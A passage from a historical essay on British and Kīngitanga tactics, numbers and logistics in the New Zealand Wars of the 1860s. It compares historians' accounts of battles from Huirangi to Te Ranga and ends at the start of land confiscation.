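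Collinson had suggested blowing a gap in the fence with bags of gunpowder, and the Royal Engineers had tested the idea at Chatham in England. Pasley accepted that it worked well enough on an undefended fence, but he thought the chance of placing a bag against a real pā was extremely remote, because defenders could shoot from projections at anyone who reached the foot of the fence.

Pratt tried another approach in October at the Kaihihi River, where the Taranaki iwi had built three pā. He brought 800 men and an 8-inch gun. Pulling the gun took 18 bullocks, and carrying its equipment and ammunition took more than 40 others. The soldiers started a trench 250 yards from the strongest pā. Its defenders held their fire at first, apparently expecting an assault. By the time they understood what the British were doing, the breastwork was nearly finished. The shells passed through the fence without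 bringing it down but reached the rifle pits behind it, only some of which had roofs. The garrison left that night.

Māori builders responded quickly. Pasley reports that they came to see the palisaded pā as a "shell-trap" and began to spread their rifle pits along the edge of the forest, hidden from the front and with a way out behind. At Huirangi, near Waitara, one such line ran for more than a mile. Gunners could not see it, and infantry who charged it would at best have captured empty pits. Pratt decided to dig through the middle of the line.

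A sap is a trench dug towards an enemy position under cover. The leading digger pushed a sap roller, a large basketwork cylinder, ahead of him to stop bullets. He placed gabions, which are open-ended wicker baskets, along the exposed side and filled them with the earth he dug out, and the men behind him deepened and widened the trench. A single sap had a bank on one side, but where fire came from both directions the diggers made a double sap, with a bank on each side. Pratt was short of gabions, so his men replaced those in the finished stretches with fern and earth and reused them further forward. The Taranaki soil helped because vertical cuts in it stood without support.

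Redoubts protected the diggers from attack. Te Ara counts eight redoubts, six of them on several kilometres of trench. The work went fairly fast at first. The sap towards Huirangi began on 22 January 1861, about half a mile from the forest, and advanced at most about 150 yards a day. The defenders left on 27 January, when the sap had almost cut their line in two.

The next stage was much slower. The sixth redoubt stood an estimated 2,000 yards from the pā at Te Ārei, according to the Daily Southern Cross' *Waitara*, and Leask dates the end of the Huirangi stage to 1 February. By 27 February the head of the sap was within 200 yards of the pā, according to a letter in Papers Past from a soldier or settler at the front. It had not reached the pā when the truce began on 12 March, so the men, working under fire from the front and both sides, must have averaged less than 15 yards a day over that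 last stretch.

The defenders had no artillery to destroy the head of the sap, so they had to come out and attack it. Before dawn on 23 January they stormed No. 3 Redoubt. The official report in the New Zealand Gazette's *Military Despatch and Duty State* describes an hour and a half of hard fighting. The storming party reached the 8-foot-deep ditch unseen. The bank above it was a mixture of earth and loose fern that gave way under their feet, and they couldn't pull the fern out because the branches had tangled together. The British could now shoot from cover at attackers stuck below an obstacle, as Māori had done at Ōhaeawai.

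Small raids did better. On the night of 26 February a party crept up to the sap, set fire to some gabions and stole the sap rollers. Another party came on 16 March, but an 8-inch shell that the soldiers had fastened to a roller exploded and drove the raiders off.

Settlers ridiculed all this. *Ungentlemanly Warfare* (Foy, 2023), a thesis on irregular fighting in the wars, quotes an Auckland newspaper on the "lazy style of playing war" and a settler officer, Harry Atkinson, who complained of Pratt's "sappy procedure". In London, *The Times* had already mocked Pratt in December 1860, saying that a few hundred poorly armed savages had held him up in the same year that another British force had dictated peace to the emperor of China. Pasley replied that the paper had reported twice as many troops as Pratt had and got most of its other facts wrong.

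Some critics changed their minds when they saw the ground. A Taranaki correspondent who had always favoured a charge at Te Ārei found that the defenders had dug their firing position into the edge of a cliff. Soldiers charging it would have gone over or had to turn back under fire. He now thought ordering a charge would be "wilful murder".

Foy still considers the sap totally ineffective. He cites Belich's estimate that Pratt inflicted as few as 30 casualties in four months and suffered 70, and argues that Māori raiders ravaged the country around New Plymouth while the troops were digging. But his figure of 200 ruined farms refers to October 1860, before the long sap began. Thirty casualties also seems too few for a period that included a failed assault on a redoubt and Mercer's shelling of the pits at Te Ārei. Pasley claimed a much higher figure, that the Waikato fighters left a fifth of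 their 2,000 men dead in Taranaki, but he was defending his general's reputation and gave no body count to support it.

Foy's better point is that a sap works only if the garrison has to stay. Pratt's diggers could make a position untenable, but its defenders walked away to the next one, so he could take ground with few casualties but not catch an army. Still, his method led to a ceasefire with a few dozen casualties, a much better result than another defeat like Puketakauere, where the British had suffered 64 in a morning.

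### Round Meremere by water

In the Waikato, the Kīngitanga built its first main line at Meremere, overlooking the Waikato River. It was part of a chain of positions about 22 kilometres long that ended in bush-covered hills to the east. Pratt might have spent months digging towards it, but Cameron could bypass it by river, because the Waikato ran past the front of the position and into the country behind.

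Cameron waited for the *Pioneer*, an armoured paddle steamer that arrived in October 1863, and for armoured barges to carry troops. On 31 October the flotilla took a force past Meremere and landed it about 15 kilometres upstream. The garrison left the next day, and the British took the position without an assault. Pugsley quotes Simons's verdict that Māori lost control of their land because they could not keep control of the river.

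The defenders had a few old ship's guns, which could not stop an armoured vessel, and no boats that could fight one. Their trenches were as strong as before, but the British no longer needed to pass them on foot.

However, Cameron did not get the battle he wanted. Pugsley thinks Cameron always sought to encircle and destroy his opponent, and calls the lack of a landing place close to Meremere the plan's one disappointment. The troops were 15 kilometres from the fort, so the garrison had time to slip away, and many of its fighters joined the next defensive line at Rangiriri.

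### The battle for Rangiriri

Rangiriri lay between the river and a lake, so it was hard to walk round. The main ditch and bank ran for about 500 metres between them. Near the middle stood a small redoubt with walls that rose more than 4 metres from the bottom of the ditch. The redoubt looked low from outside, and Cameron missed it both times he examined the place from the river, though Foy goes too far in saying that he made no reconnaissance.

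Cameron planned to attack the front and rear at once on 20 November. About 860 men would advance on the front, 300 would land behind the position, and another 200 sailors would stand ready. But wind and a strong current held up the boats. The guns opened fire at three in the afternoon, and by a quarter to five the rear force had still not landed. Cameron feared that darkness would let the garrison escape again, so he sent the frontal force in alone.

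The 65th Regiment crossed the ditch near the river and broke through. On its left, the 12th and 14th ran straight at the hidden redoubt with ladders that were too short, and the defenders shot nearly every man who reached the top. When the boats landed the rear force, it quickly overran the works there and many of the garrison fled towards the lake, but the redoubt held out. Cameron ordered 36 artillerymen to storm it with revolvers and swords. Captain Mercer, who had worked out how to shell the pits at Te Ārei, led them and died. A party of sailors also failed, and others then threw hand grenades over the wall. Belich counts eight assaults on the redoubt, all of which failed.

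Pugsley puts the British dead at 37 and Foy at 47. The higher number may include men who died later of wounds. At least 48 died on the Kīngitanga side, and probably more, since a soldier of the 40th Regiment wrote that the swamps stank for days with the bodies of people shot while running away.

During the night, engineers dug at the redoubt's wall to bring it down. At about five in the morning, the defenders raised a white flag. British officers went in and found that the defenders wanted to discuss terms. Cameron instead demanded their weapons and took about 180 prisoners, including many of the leading men of the lower Waikato.

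O'Malley and Pugsley disagree about nearly every stage of this battle. O'Malley writes that Cameron was convinced a frontal assault could succeed. Pugsley answers that the plan was always to attack from both directions, and that O'Malley's own figures for the two forces show this. Pugsley is right about the plan, but Cameron launched the frontal attack without the attack from the other direction, then sent two small parties against a wall that had already stopped two regiments.

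O'Malley and Pugsley also disagree about whether the British had surrounded the redoubt. O'Malley says that Cameron's report of having cut it off was totally false and that most of the defenders escaped overnight. Pugsley says that most had fled the previous afternoon, when the boats landed, and that by dark only the redoubt was left, with about 180 people packed into a space the size of a small house. The number of bodies in the swamp supports Pugsley, because soldiers could hardly have shot so many people there at night. But he accepts that Wiremu Tāmihana, and possibly the King, got out through the ring of soldiers, so the ring had gaps.

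Pugsley is less convincing about the white flag. He asks what choice the defenders had except to surrender. They probably had very little, with the enemy on all sides and engineers under the wall, but that doesn't tell us what they meant by the flag. Foy thinks they misunderstood its meaning. They had good reason to think it meant a truce, because both sides had used it that way in Taranaki. At Matarikoriko in December 1860, the defenders showed a white flag after a day of fighting, both sides stopped, and the next morning the garrison was gone. A white flag also flew over Te Ārei during the truce of March 1861. Tāmihana was on his way back with several hundred men when the redoubt fell, so a pause to talk could have helped the defenders a great deal.

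Belich therefore seems right that Cameron took the prisoners by treating an offer to talk as a surrender, and Pugsley seems right that Cameron would probably have taken most of them anyway. The loss was a disaster for the Kīngitanga because its fighters had usually been able to leave a fort and defend the next one, and this time many could not.

### Pāterangi and the march on Rangiaowhia

The next main line, four pā spread over about five miles, protected the farms of the upper Waikato. The pā were sited to cover the roads and tracks into the district and to support one another. Pāterangi was the largest. Gustavus von Tempsky, an officer of the Forest Rangers, scouted it for Cameron and thought it "a fearful place to storm". Cameron agreed, and for weeks his guns and marksmen exchanged fire with the garrison from a distance. *The New Zealand wars* records that the assault everyone expected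 never came.

Rangiaowhia, a village with large fields and flour mills nearby, lay behind the Pāterangi line. The Kīngitanga had placed its forts to protect this food supply, whereas Kawiti had built Ruapekapeka in empty forest and lost nothing when he left it. If the British could reach Rangiaowhia, it would hardly matter who held Pāterangi.

On the night of 20 February 1864, about 1,230 men set out with as little equipment as possible. Māori guides and the Forest Rangers led them through bush and steep ground at the edge of the line, and they passed the forts unnoticed. At daybreak the mounted troops rode into Rangiaowhia ahead of the infantry.

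What happened next still causes grief and anger. In Pugsley's account, people inside the houses fired on the soldiers and killed some of them. Other soldiers, enraged, burned and shot in return, refused to let people surrender, and ignored their officers' orders to stop. He compares this with killings by New Zealand troops on the Somme. He also considers the village a legitimate target because its people fed the army at Pāterangi.

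Māori accounts describe an attack on a place of refuge, where most of the people were women, children and elderly people. According to local tradition, soldiers burned some of them alive in a house and shot others who were trying to surrender. Foy cites a statement by Whitiora Te Kumete as a source for the claim that Cameron had agreed to treat Rangiaowhia as a safe haven. Foy thinks it very unlikely that Cameron made such a promise, because the village was too important to the war, but he gives no direct evidence against it.

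The two accounts are closer than they first appear, since Pugsley himself says that soldiers killed people who were trying to surrender. A village can both supply an army and shelter families. Supplying food to an army could justify seizing the village's mills and crops, but not shooting people who had given up. It is harder to settle whether Cameron made a promise, but if the villagers believed he had, that would explain why so many of them stayed within reach of his army.

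The march had the military effect Cameron wanted. The defenders left Pāterangi to try to save the district and met the British at Hairini, a ridge near Rangiaowhia, where they had little time to dig in. The British beat them there and took the strongest line in the Waikato without attacking any of its forts.

This method worked because the defenders could not safely ignore it. Cameron also needed guides who knew the way, and he depended on local people for this, as the British had depended on Nene's people in the north.

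### Ōrākau

At the end of March about 300 people began to fortify a low rise at Ōrākau, a few kilometres from the captured villages. They included Ngāti Maniapoto, Ngāti Raukawa and a large party from the Urewera ranges to the east. The site had no water and no covered way out. Foy says Rewi Maniapoto, the leading Ngāti Maniapoto chief, argued against it and that the Urewera men overruled him because a prophet had promised them victory in open battle.

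Brigadier General Carey learned of the pā while Māori were still building it. At midnight on 30 March he sent Major Blyth with 250 men on a roundabout march that crossed the Pūniu River twice and brought them behind the pā before daylight. Another column went to one side, and Carey took the main force to the front. So far he had done what Nelson had tried to do at Puketakauere, but with enough men to hold each position.

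Carey's advance party rushed the pā without waiting for the rest, and the defenders drove it back. He stopped the assaults and started a sap, which his men dug for two days while troops all round the pā kept the garrison from fetching water. On 2 April the British broke into the outer defences. The defenders, with women and children among them, came out together on the southern side, pushed through the cordon and ran for the river.

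Simons says that up to 160 Māori died trying to reach safety, more than half the garrison and far more than any British assault had killed inside a pā. Pugsley describes soldiers firing into a crowd that was protecting its chiefs and families as it retreated, with the same loss of control as at Rangiaowhia. Pratt had used a sap against people who could leave whenever they liked, but the sap at Ōrākau drove the defenders into the open, where mounted troops and Forest Rangers were waiting to chase them.

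### How much did the irregulars matter?

The colony formed the Forest Rangers in August 1863 to hunt Māori raiding parties in the bush south of Auckland. A newspaper advertisement called for men to carry out operations "not in the power of ordinary troops". Their commanders, Von Tempsky and William Jackson, wanted good shots who could live in the forest for long periods and act without waiting for orders. The Rangers tracked raiders, laid ambushes, escorted convoys and scouted forts.

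Foy argues that the Rangers changed how Cameron thought about war. His best evidence comes from the weeks before the march on Rangiaowhia. On 11 February, Māori fighters ambushed soldiers who were bathing in the Mangapiko River near Pāterangi. The Rangers came to the soldiers' aid, crossed the river and drove the attackers out of an old pā in thick bush. The officer in charge, Lieutenant Colonel Havelock, praised the Rangers' discipline and skill at finding hidden opponents. Cameron then relied on their scouting to plan the night march, and later took some of them into his personal guard.

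Foy's argument about Paparata, the pā at the eastern end of the Meremere chain, is weaker. He says that von Tempsky and another officer crept into the pā, that the defenders left after finding signs of the visit, and that this opened the way south. But the main garrison at Meremere left the day after the river landing, which is a simpler explanation for the collapse of the whole chain.

Foy also presents the March 1860 fight at Waireka, in Taranaki, as a victory for irregular methods. He accepts a naval captain's claim that his men inflicted about 100 casualties when they stormed a pā there. But NZHistory calls Waireka "a much-exaggerated skirmish", and Pasley, who admired the attack, says the sailors took the pā almost without resistance.

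Settlers were not natural bush fighters either. Pasley tells how militia officers in Taranaki offered to take small parties out at night to ambush raiders. Pratt agreed, but the next day the men refused. They said they would go where they were ordered but would not volunteer for such dangerous work. The Rangers were effective because their officers picked suitable men and trained them.

The Rangers were also few. They could find a path round Pāterangi, but using it took more than a thousand other troops, and ordinary soldiers dug the sap at Ōrākau. The Rangers gave the regular army accurate knowledge of where the enemy was and what he had built, which it had lacked since 1845. Cameron had that knowledge at Pāterangi and avoided an assault. He had much less of it at Rangiriri and Gate Pā.

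### From Gate Pā to Te Ranga

Less than four weeks after Ōrākau, Cameron sent 300 men into the breach at Gate Pā and was defeated. In June, Puhirake's people began a new fort at Te Ranga, about 5 kilometres farther inland, which gave the British a chance to make up for the defeat. By then Cameron had left Tauranga, and Colonel Greer was in command.

On the morning of 21 June Greer marched out with about 600 men and found a Māori force of similar size digging a line of rifle pits across a ridge. The defenders had no proper fence and had not built covered shelters like those that had kept the garrison of Gate Pā alive. Greer spread his men out and kept up steady fire for about two hours while more troops and a gun came up from the camp. Then he ordered a bayonet charge. The defenders fired one heavy volley, much of it too high, and had no time to reload before the soldiers reached them.

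More than 100 Māori died at Te Ranga, including Puhirake and Taratoa. The British had 13 killed and 39 wounded. At Ōhaeawai the fence had held the attackers in front of the defenders' guns for over two minutes, and at Gate Pā the maze of trenches had broken them up inside. At Te Ranga nothing stopped them from reaching the pits together, and at close quarters their bayonets and numbers overcame the defenders' shotguns.

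This was still a frontal assault, but Greer made it at the one moment when it was likely to work. In April, his orders had kept him in camp while the same opponents dug in at Gate Pā. He may have learned the value of speed from that, and in June he was free to attack.

### Did the British learn steadily?

O'Malley thinks that British officers rarely learned from their predecessors' mistakes. Belich, who usually agrees with O'Malley, ranked Cameron among the best Victorian generals. The order of events makes it hard to agree fully with either. Pratt was already sapping (digging trenches toward Māori defences) in 1860, but Cameron still stormed Rangiriri in 1863. Cameron went round Pāterangi in February 1864, but stormed Gate Pā in April.

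Between his two big assaults, at Rangiriri and Gate Pā, Cameron got better at getting soldiers into a pā but not at finding out what they would face inside. At Rangiriri the rear force had depended on boats and came late, so at Gate Pā he marched it into place the night before. The ladders had been too short at Rangiriri, and at Gate Pā he used far more artillery and made a breach that men could run through. But in both battles he attacked late in the afternoon because he feared that the garrison would escape in the dark, and his men ran into a strong position that he did not know was there.

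The choice of method also depended on the ground. Cameron could go round Meremere because a river ran past it, and round Pāterangi because a path led past it to a village worth reaching. Gate Pā had swamps on both sides and protected nothing he wanted to seize. He could still have starved the garrison or dug towards it, as Carey had just done at Ōrākau. The trench he started after the repulse shows that digging was possible, though it would have taken a few more days. He had beaten the Kīngitanga by being patient, but he probably thought he no longer needed patience at Gate Pā, where he had 1,700 men and the heaviest guns of the war.

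## Why numbers and supply outweighed battlefield success

About 111 of the 12,000 or so British soldiers then in New Zealand were killed or wounded in Cameron's defeat at Gate Pā. Eight weeks later Greer attacked the victors, Puhirake's people, at Te Ranga and killed more than 100 of them. They had no second army to replace these losses.

### Counting the two sides

Belich's 18,000 is the largest figure in common use for the Crown's army. In his television series *The New Zealand wars*, he gives this as the peak number of imperial and colonial troops in 1864, and compares it with a Māori population of little more than 50,000 men, women and children. People often misquote the figure. A catalogue summary of Belich's book, for example, calls all 18,000 "British troops", which is far too many. The Department of Conservation's survey of forts puts the British peak at just over 11,000 in early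 1864, and an NZ Herald article gives about 12,000. The colonial commander Whitmore (1902), in *The last Maori War in New Zealand under the Self-reliant Policy*, remembered 14,000 British troops and 17,000 men altogether, not counting Māori allies.

Colonial units account for most of the difference. Cowan's *The New Zealand wars* lists 3,176 volunteers and militia on duty around Auckland and 375 men in the colony's own cavalry. The Waikato Militia, whose men enlisted in return for confiscated land, eventually had about 4,000. With 11,000 regulars, the total is roughly 18,500. But the Auckland men went home as the Waikato Militia gradually relieved them. So 18,000 is a fair count of everyone the Crown called out for the campaign, but probably nearer 16,000 were serving on any one day.

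Estimates of Māori numbers are rougher. The online encyclopedia article *New Zealand wars* cites Belich's view that at least 4,000 Māori fought in 1863–64, about a third of the men available. It estimates that the forces at the main positions numbered between 1,000 and 2,000.

| | Crown | Māori opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who served, 1863–64 | About 18,000 | At least 4,000 |
| Serving at one time | About 12,000 regulars, plus colonial units | 1,000 to 2,000 at the main positions |
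| At the front near Pāterangi, early 1864 | About 3,600 | About 2,000 |
| Source of food | Farms, imports and a long supply line | Their own fields |
| Source of new fighters | Regiments from overseas and recruits from Australia | Other iwi, if they could get through |

The Crown had about four and a half times as many people as its Māori opponents over the whole campaign, and at least six times as many at any one time. Comparing the Crown's 18,000 with the 2,000 in a Māori garrison exaggerates the gap, because the first figure counts everyone who served during the campaign and the second counts only those present at one time.

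The odds were much closer at the front. *British Logistics in the New Zealand Wars, 1845-66* (Taylor, 2004), a doctoral thesis by a New Zealand Army officer, records that Cameron gathered rations for about 3,600 men before he advanced on Pāterangi, where some 2,000 defenders were waiting. He had fewer than two soldiers for each defender because most of his army was behind him, guarding and moving supplies.

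The Māori population was also shrinking while the settler population grew. In 1844 there were an estimated 73,900 Māori and 12,400 settlers. By 1861 there were about 55,000 Māori and 102,000 settlers, and by 1874 about 46,000 Māori and 300,000 settlers. Much of the settler growth was in the South Island, far from the fighting. More than a quarter of the 172,000 settlers counted in 1864 lived in Otago, where there was a gold rush, though some of the Waikato Militia's recruits came from Otago.

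### The road, the depot and the supply line

In December 1861, while he was still talking peace in the Waikato, Grey asked Cameron to have his troops build a road from Drury, south of Auckland, to the Waikato River. According to Prickett (2003), in *The History and Archaeology of Queen's Redoubt, South Auckland*, he wanted it for "either defensive or aggressive operations". About 2,300 soldiers camped along the route. Between New Year's Day and June 1862, they replaced a bridle track with 12 miles (19 kilometres) of metalled road to the river, much of it through heavy forest. This part of the Great South Road, including a later branch to the Mangatāwhiri Stream, cost £40,000.

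Queen's Redoubt stood near the southern end of the road, close to the stream that marked the Waikato border. It was an earthwork 100 yards (91 metres) square, with a ditch about 8 feet deep and 27 huts for stores, a hospital and 450 men. Few other British redoubts in New Zealand were nearly as big. Cameron moved his headquarters there the day before the invasion, and by mid-October 1863 it held two months' stores. A telegraph line connected it to Auckland by late November.

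The supply line grew longer as the army advanced. By March 1864, stores travelled about 270 kilometres from Auckland to Te Awamutu in ten stages, by cart, rowing boat, packhorse, canoe and steamer. Workers handled some loads sixteen times and stole so much on the way, especially rum, that the navy refused responsibility for the cargo.

The army had formed its own Transport Corps in 1861, partly because a civilian driver cost eight shillings a day and a soldier cost one. Between July and December 1863 the corps in Auckland province grew from 232 officers and men to 732, and from 228 horses to 926. Cowan puts the corps at 1,526 men and 2,244 animals at the height of the war.

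If the animals each needed about 9 kilograms of fodder a day, 2,244 of them would have eaten 20 tonnes daily, more than the roughly 17 tonnes that 12,000 soldiers would have eaten at 1.4 kilograms each. Bullocks could graze, so the real load was smaller, but the estimate explains why a supply officer quoted by Taylor thought fodder was his hardest problem. Britain shipped compressed fodder in December 1863, but it arrived the following May, after the Waikato fighting had ended.

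### Raids that nearly worked

The supply line also needed guards. For the first three months of the invasion, Māori raiding parties ambushed convoys and attacked farms between Auckland and the Waikato. Cameron had to clear the bush beside the road and build more redoubts before he could advance. Belich, whom Taylor cites, estimates that by October the overland route occupied 80 per cent of the available troops. John Gorst, a former government official in the Waikato, thought that small bands in the forest did more harm than the 1,000 men at Meremere.

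The raids almost stopped at the end of September, and von Tempsky could not understand why. The steamers and the new militia had made the British less vulnerable, and the Kīngitanga's war leaders disapproved of picking off stragglers. The Kīngitanga may also have lacked the men to keep ambushing carts in the forest, because it was trying to hold large forts just as the spring planting began.

A stronger campaign against the supply line might have achieved more than any of the forts. The accidental loss of one steamer came closer to stopping the invasion than the heavy British losses at Rangiriri did. On 8 February 1864 the *Avon* hit a snag and sank with ten days' supplies for the troops in front of Pāterangi. Its replacement ran aground on the way and didn't arrive until 14 February. Carts and canoes brought up some food from a reserve at Ngāruawāhia, but Cameron and Commodore Wiseman later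 said that a few more days' delay would have forced the army to retreat.

However, the British could recover from such accidents because they had stocked depots all along the route and opened a second supply line from the west coast at Raglan. In January, Cameron sent more than a regiment to Raglan to live off the stores there. Raiders would have had to keep attacking the line for months, in country where the British were adding posts and clearing cover.

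### The men in the forts also grew the food

Most Māori fighters had crops to plant and harvest, so a large garrison could not stay together for long. Groups took turns at the front, where they fought or dug for a time before others replaced them and they went home. Taylor, following Belich, calls this a "shift system". It let the Kīngitanga keep a line occupied for months, but it required far more people than were in the trenches on any given day. After each campaign the force had to disperse.

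The forts required a lot of this labour. The Kīngitanga built major lines at Meremere, Rangiriri and Pāterangi within about a year. The Department of Conservation's survey concludes that Māori could not sustain this level of manpower beyond one spring and summer.

The garrisons also needed a great deal of food. If 2,000 people at Pāterangi lived mostly on potatoes and each ate 3 kilograms a day, they needed 6 tonnes daily, or about 60 packhorse loads. Packhorses brought food from Rangiaowhia and the farms around it. The fields were therefore as important as the forts, and losing the district in February 1864 was worse than losing any trench. The British took about 3,000 acres (1,200 hectares) of wheat and vegetables there and at nearby Kihikihi, including enough potatoes to feed their own field force through the winter.

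The effects showed at Ōrākau five weeks later. The defenders ate raw potatoes because they had no water, and when their bullets ran out they fired peach stones and plugs of wood. The British issued some 40,000 cartridges in one day. The loss of Rangiaowhia and Kihikihi helps to explain why there was so little in the fort. Taylor says it had left the garrison without food, but that is too simple, because a site with no water could not have withstood a siege even with full stores.

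Auckland's settlers also needed the same men in two places. Within three months of the invasion, nearly every able-bodied man in the town between 16 and 55 was on military duty. One militia company of about 100 included four farmers, five blacksmiths, two shipwrights and a boat builder, all of whom the army needed at their usual work. Flour rose to £30 a ton on the open market, more than twice what the army's contractor had agreed to charge. Unlike the Kīngitanga, which had nowhere to buy food if it missed a harvest, the Crown could bring in help from outside. It bought two shiploads of flour from Tasmania and recruited the Waikato Militia, mainly in Australia, so that the townsmen could go back to work.

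### Losses as a share of the force

Māori defenders usually lost fewer people than the British troops who attacked them, but their forces were much smaller. The table compares three battles and leaves out prisoners. The Rangiriri figures include only deaths, because the number of Māori wounded is unknown, and are based on an assumed garrison of 500 at the start of the day.

| Battle | Side | Force present | Losses | Share of force |
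|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ōhaeawai, 1845 | British | About 615 | About 110 killed and wounded | 18% |
| Ōhaeawai, 1845 | Māori | About 100 | About 10 killed and wounded | 10% |
| Rangiriri, 1863 | British | About 1,360 | 37 to 47 killed | 3% |
| Rangiriri, 1863 | Māori | 500 (assumed) | At least 48 killed | 10% |
| Gate Pā, 1864 | British | About 1,700 | 111 killed and wounded | 6.5% |
| Gate Pā, 1864 | Māori | About 235 | 44 to 57 killed and wounded | 19 to 24% |

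Ōhaeawai was a Māori victory whether measured by casualties or by the share of each force lost. If the garrison numbered 250, as the British believed, its losses were 4 per cent. At Gate Pā the defenders inflicted roughly two to two and a half times as many casualties as they suffered, but lost about three to four times as large a share of their force as the British did. Even if the fort held 300 people, the lowest estimate of Māori casualties would be 15 per cent of the force.

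The comparison looks a little less lopsided when losses are measured against the forces in the whole campaign. The British losses at Gate Pā were about 0.6 per cent of the 18,000 people who served the Crown, while the defenders' losses were 1.1 to 1.4 per cent of the 4,000 who fought against it. The defenders therefore lost about twice as large a share of their side's total force as the British did, in the most famous Māori victory of the 1860s.

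Rangiriri was far more damaging than the table suggests because the British also captured about 180 people there, more than a third of the assumed garrison. The prisoners and the 48 known dead made up nearly 6 per cent of everyone who fought the Crown in 1863–64. An equal proportional loss for Cameron would have been about 1,000 people. Te Ara estimates that about 560 British and colonial troops, 250 kūpapa and 2,000 Māori who fought against the Crown died in all the New Zealand Wars.

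The British could also replace their dead. The 70th Regiment had come from India, and the 68th came from Rangoon, in Burma, and fought at Gate Pā soon after landing. The Kīngitanga's best hope of reinforcement was the East Coast, where about ten iwi raised a force to fight in the Waikato. According to Cowan's *The New Zealand wars*, they planned to march through the country of Te Arawa, who opposed them and helped turn back a large party at Maketū.

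These men also grew food and supported families, so a community lost more than a soldier when one of them died. O'Malley's article *The New Zealand wars* reports that at least 71 Māori died in a week of fighting at Waerenga-a-Hika, near Gisborne, in November 1865. About 1,500 Māori lived in the district, so nearly one in twenty died. O'Malley also believes that, in proportion to population, the Waikato tribes may have had more people killed and wounded than New Zealand's troops did in the First World War. In Scoop's *Devastating impact of the Waikato War revisited* (2014), he accepts that others may dispute his estimates, which are partly based on census figures.

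### Māori allies of the Crown

Whitmore's total of 17,000 left out "native auxiliaries", as do most counts of the Crown's forces. Early writers attributed the kūpapa's support for the government to loyalty to the Queen. In *Ngati Porou Leadership*, a thesis on an East Coast iwi that fought on the government's side, Soutar (2000) argues that later historians repeated this explanation without properly examining what the iwi themselves wanted. A Māori line on his title page, roughly "for we are still alive, and so is our land", suggests a more practical reason. An iwi might help the government in the hope of keeping its land and settling disputes with local rivals. It could fight hard for those aims in its own district without wanting the Crown to rule everywhere.

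Nobody has a reliable total for kūpapa, and their numbers changed with each campaign. Te Ara's *Thomas Porter with kūpapa* counts about 150 alongside 770 Europeans in the force that first fought Tītokowaru in 1868, or about one in six. Their share of the Crown side's deaths across the wars was higher, at about three in ten if Te Ara's estimates are right. Much of their fighting was against other Māori, especially on the East Coast in 1865.

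In the Waikato, Māori allies of the British often did their most important work away from the battlefield. Two chiefs on the lower river, Te Wheoro and Waata Kukutai, built pā near the British supply route before the invasion, and from August 1863 their men carried the army's stores by canoe. On 7 September, raiders attacked this supply line at the Camerontown depot, beside Kukutai's pā. They drove off the Māori guard, killed James Armitage, the magistrate who organised the canoes, and burned so many tarpaulins that the army later lost stores to the rain. When the *Avon* sank, Māori canoes again carried food over the last stretch to the front.

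Others served as guides, as on the night march around Pāterangi. An iwi that joined the Crown or stayed neutral also deprived the Kīngitanga of fighters and could close a road to its supporters. Counting the kūpapa in any one column therefore understates their effect on the war.

### Did numbers decide the war?

Belich concludes that the British won by overwhelming numbers, as the Goths did against the Romans. Taylor objects that small forces have often beaten larger ones, and gives more credit to the quality of British logistics and to a strategy of attacking Māori food supplies. Other historians have emphasised weapons or the lack of Māori unity.

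Weapons are the weakest of these explanations. The British had Enfield rifles in the First Taranaki War and received Armstrong guns before it ended, but neither side clearly won. They had much the same weapons in the Waikato and won decisively. The river steamers were a technical advantage there, though mostly because they moved troops and food.

Cameron's generalship mattered. He saved many lives by going round Pāterangi, where a worse commander might have wasted his army in an attack. But he also made serious mistakes at Rangiriri and Gate Pā, and his superior numbers let him carry on after both. The Kīngitanga could not recover so easily from the surrender at Rangiriri.

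Taylor makes a strong case for logistics, since 12,000 soldiers would have been no use in the Waikato without enough food. He also shows that extra men could be a burden. The army's growth in late 1863 was one of the main reasons its supply system was in serious trouble by the end of December, and a shortage of transport officers made this worse. Still, he separates quality from quantity too sharply. British supply officers improvised well, but often by buying several hundred more horses or raising another company of boatmen. The Kīngitanga also had capable organisers, who had prepared food and forts for at least 18 months, but they had neither hundreds more horses to buy nor the money to buy them.

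In a review of Belich's book, the historian Keith Sinclair (1989) defended his earlier view that Māori had no coordinated strategy. He pointed out that they did not combine their attacks on the settlements, and that Te Kooti and Tītokowaru fought separate campaigns at the same time. This is fair, although the Kīngitanga did bring many iwi together to hold its main lines. Disunity also reduced the number of fighters. If only a third of the available men fought the Crown, full unity could in theory have tripled the force to 12,000, about as many as Britain sent. But with that many men away from their fields, the force would have run out of food even sooner.

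Tītokowaru's war in 1868–69 is a useful comparison because most of the imperial troops had left by then. Tītokowaru virtually destroyed the government's only remaining field force at Te Ngutu o te Manu, according to Sinclair, and took control of southern Taranaki. His followers then deserted him, apparently because of an affair with another chief's wife. With the odds less uneven, a Māori leader could win a campaign as well as a battle, and Tītokowaru's eventual defeat had little to do with the size of the enemy's army.

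Numbers therefore seem the best single explanation for the Crown's victory in 1863–64, if they include the animals, money and food that kept the troops at the front. Logistics turned those resources into an advantage, and Cameron's attack on the farms made the other side's shortage much worse.

### How long could Britain keep an army there?

Britain was unwilling to keep so many soldiers in New Zealand indefinitely. The colony was supposed to pay £40 a year for each regular, or £400,000 for 10,000 men. The colony's own military spending was about £12,000 a month, or £144,000 a year, and rising. Before the invasion, the War Office had questioned the cost of the Transport Corps and asked how much the colony would pay. The army also faced other demands, including the aftermath of the Indian rebellion and, in 1865, an uprising in Jamaica.

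Cameron came to oppose further campaigns. In 1865 he thought Grey's plan for a war along the coast between Taranaki and Whanganui was unnecessary and contrary to imperial policy. He tried to send the first regiments away that May, but Grey blocked him. About 10,000 imperial troops were still in the colony at the end of the year, according to the local-history site Yesteryears, and the first regiment sailed in January 1866.

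After that the army shrank quickly. When a clergyman visited Queen's Redoubt in June 1866, the officers told him they hoped to escape from "this horrid country". In March 1867 the authorities advertised the redoubt's buildings for auction, and by December only 1,455 soldiers and family members remained in New Zealand.

The Kīngitanga therefore faced the full strength of the imperial army for about two and a half years. If it had kept its forces together until 1866, it would have faced a much weaker opponent. But it could fully garrison its large forts for only one spring and summer, and by the following autumn Cameron's soldiers were eating its crops.

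## How confiscation and settlement made the conquest last

If Cameron's army had eaten the Waikato's crops for a winter and then gone home, the Kīngitanga's people could have returned and replanted their fields. The colonial government intended to keep the fields and settle armed farmers on them. Grey had taken no land in the north in 1846, but in the 1860s he and his ministers chose raupatu, meaning conquest and the land confiscation that came with it.

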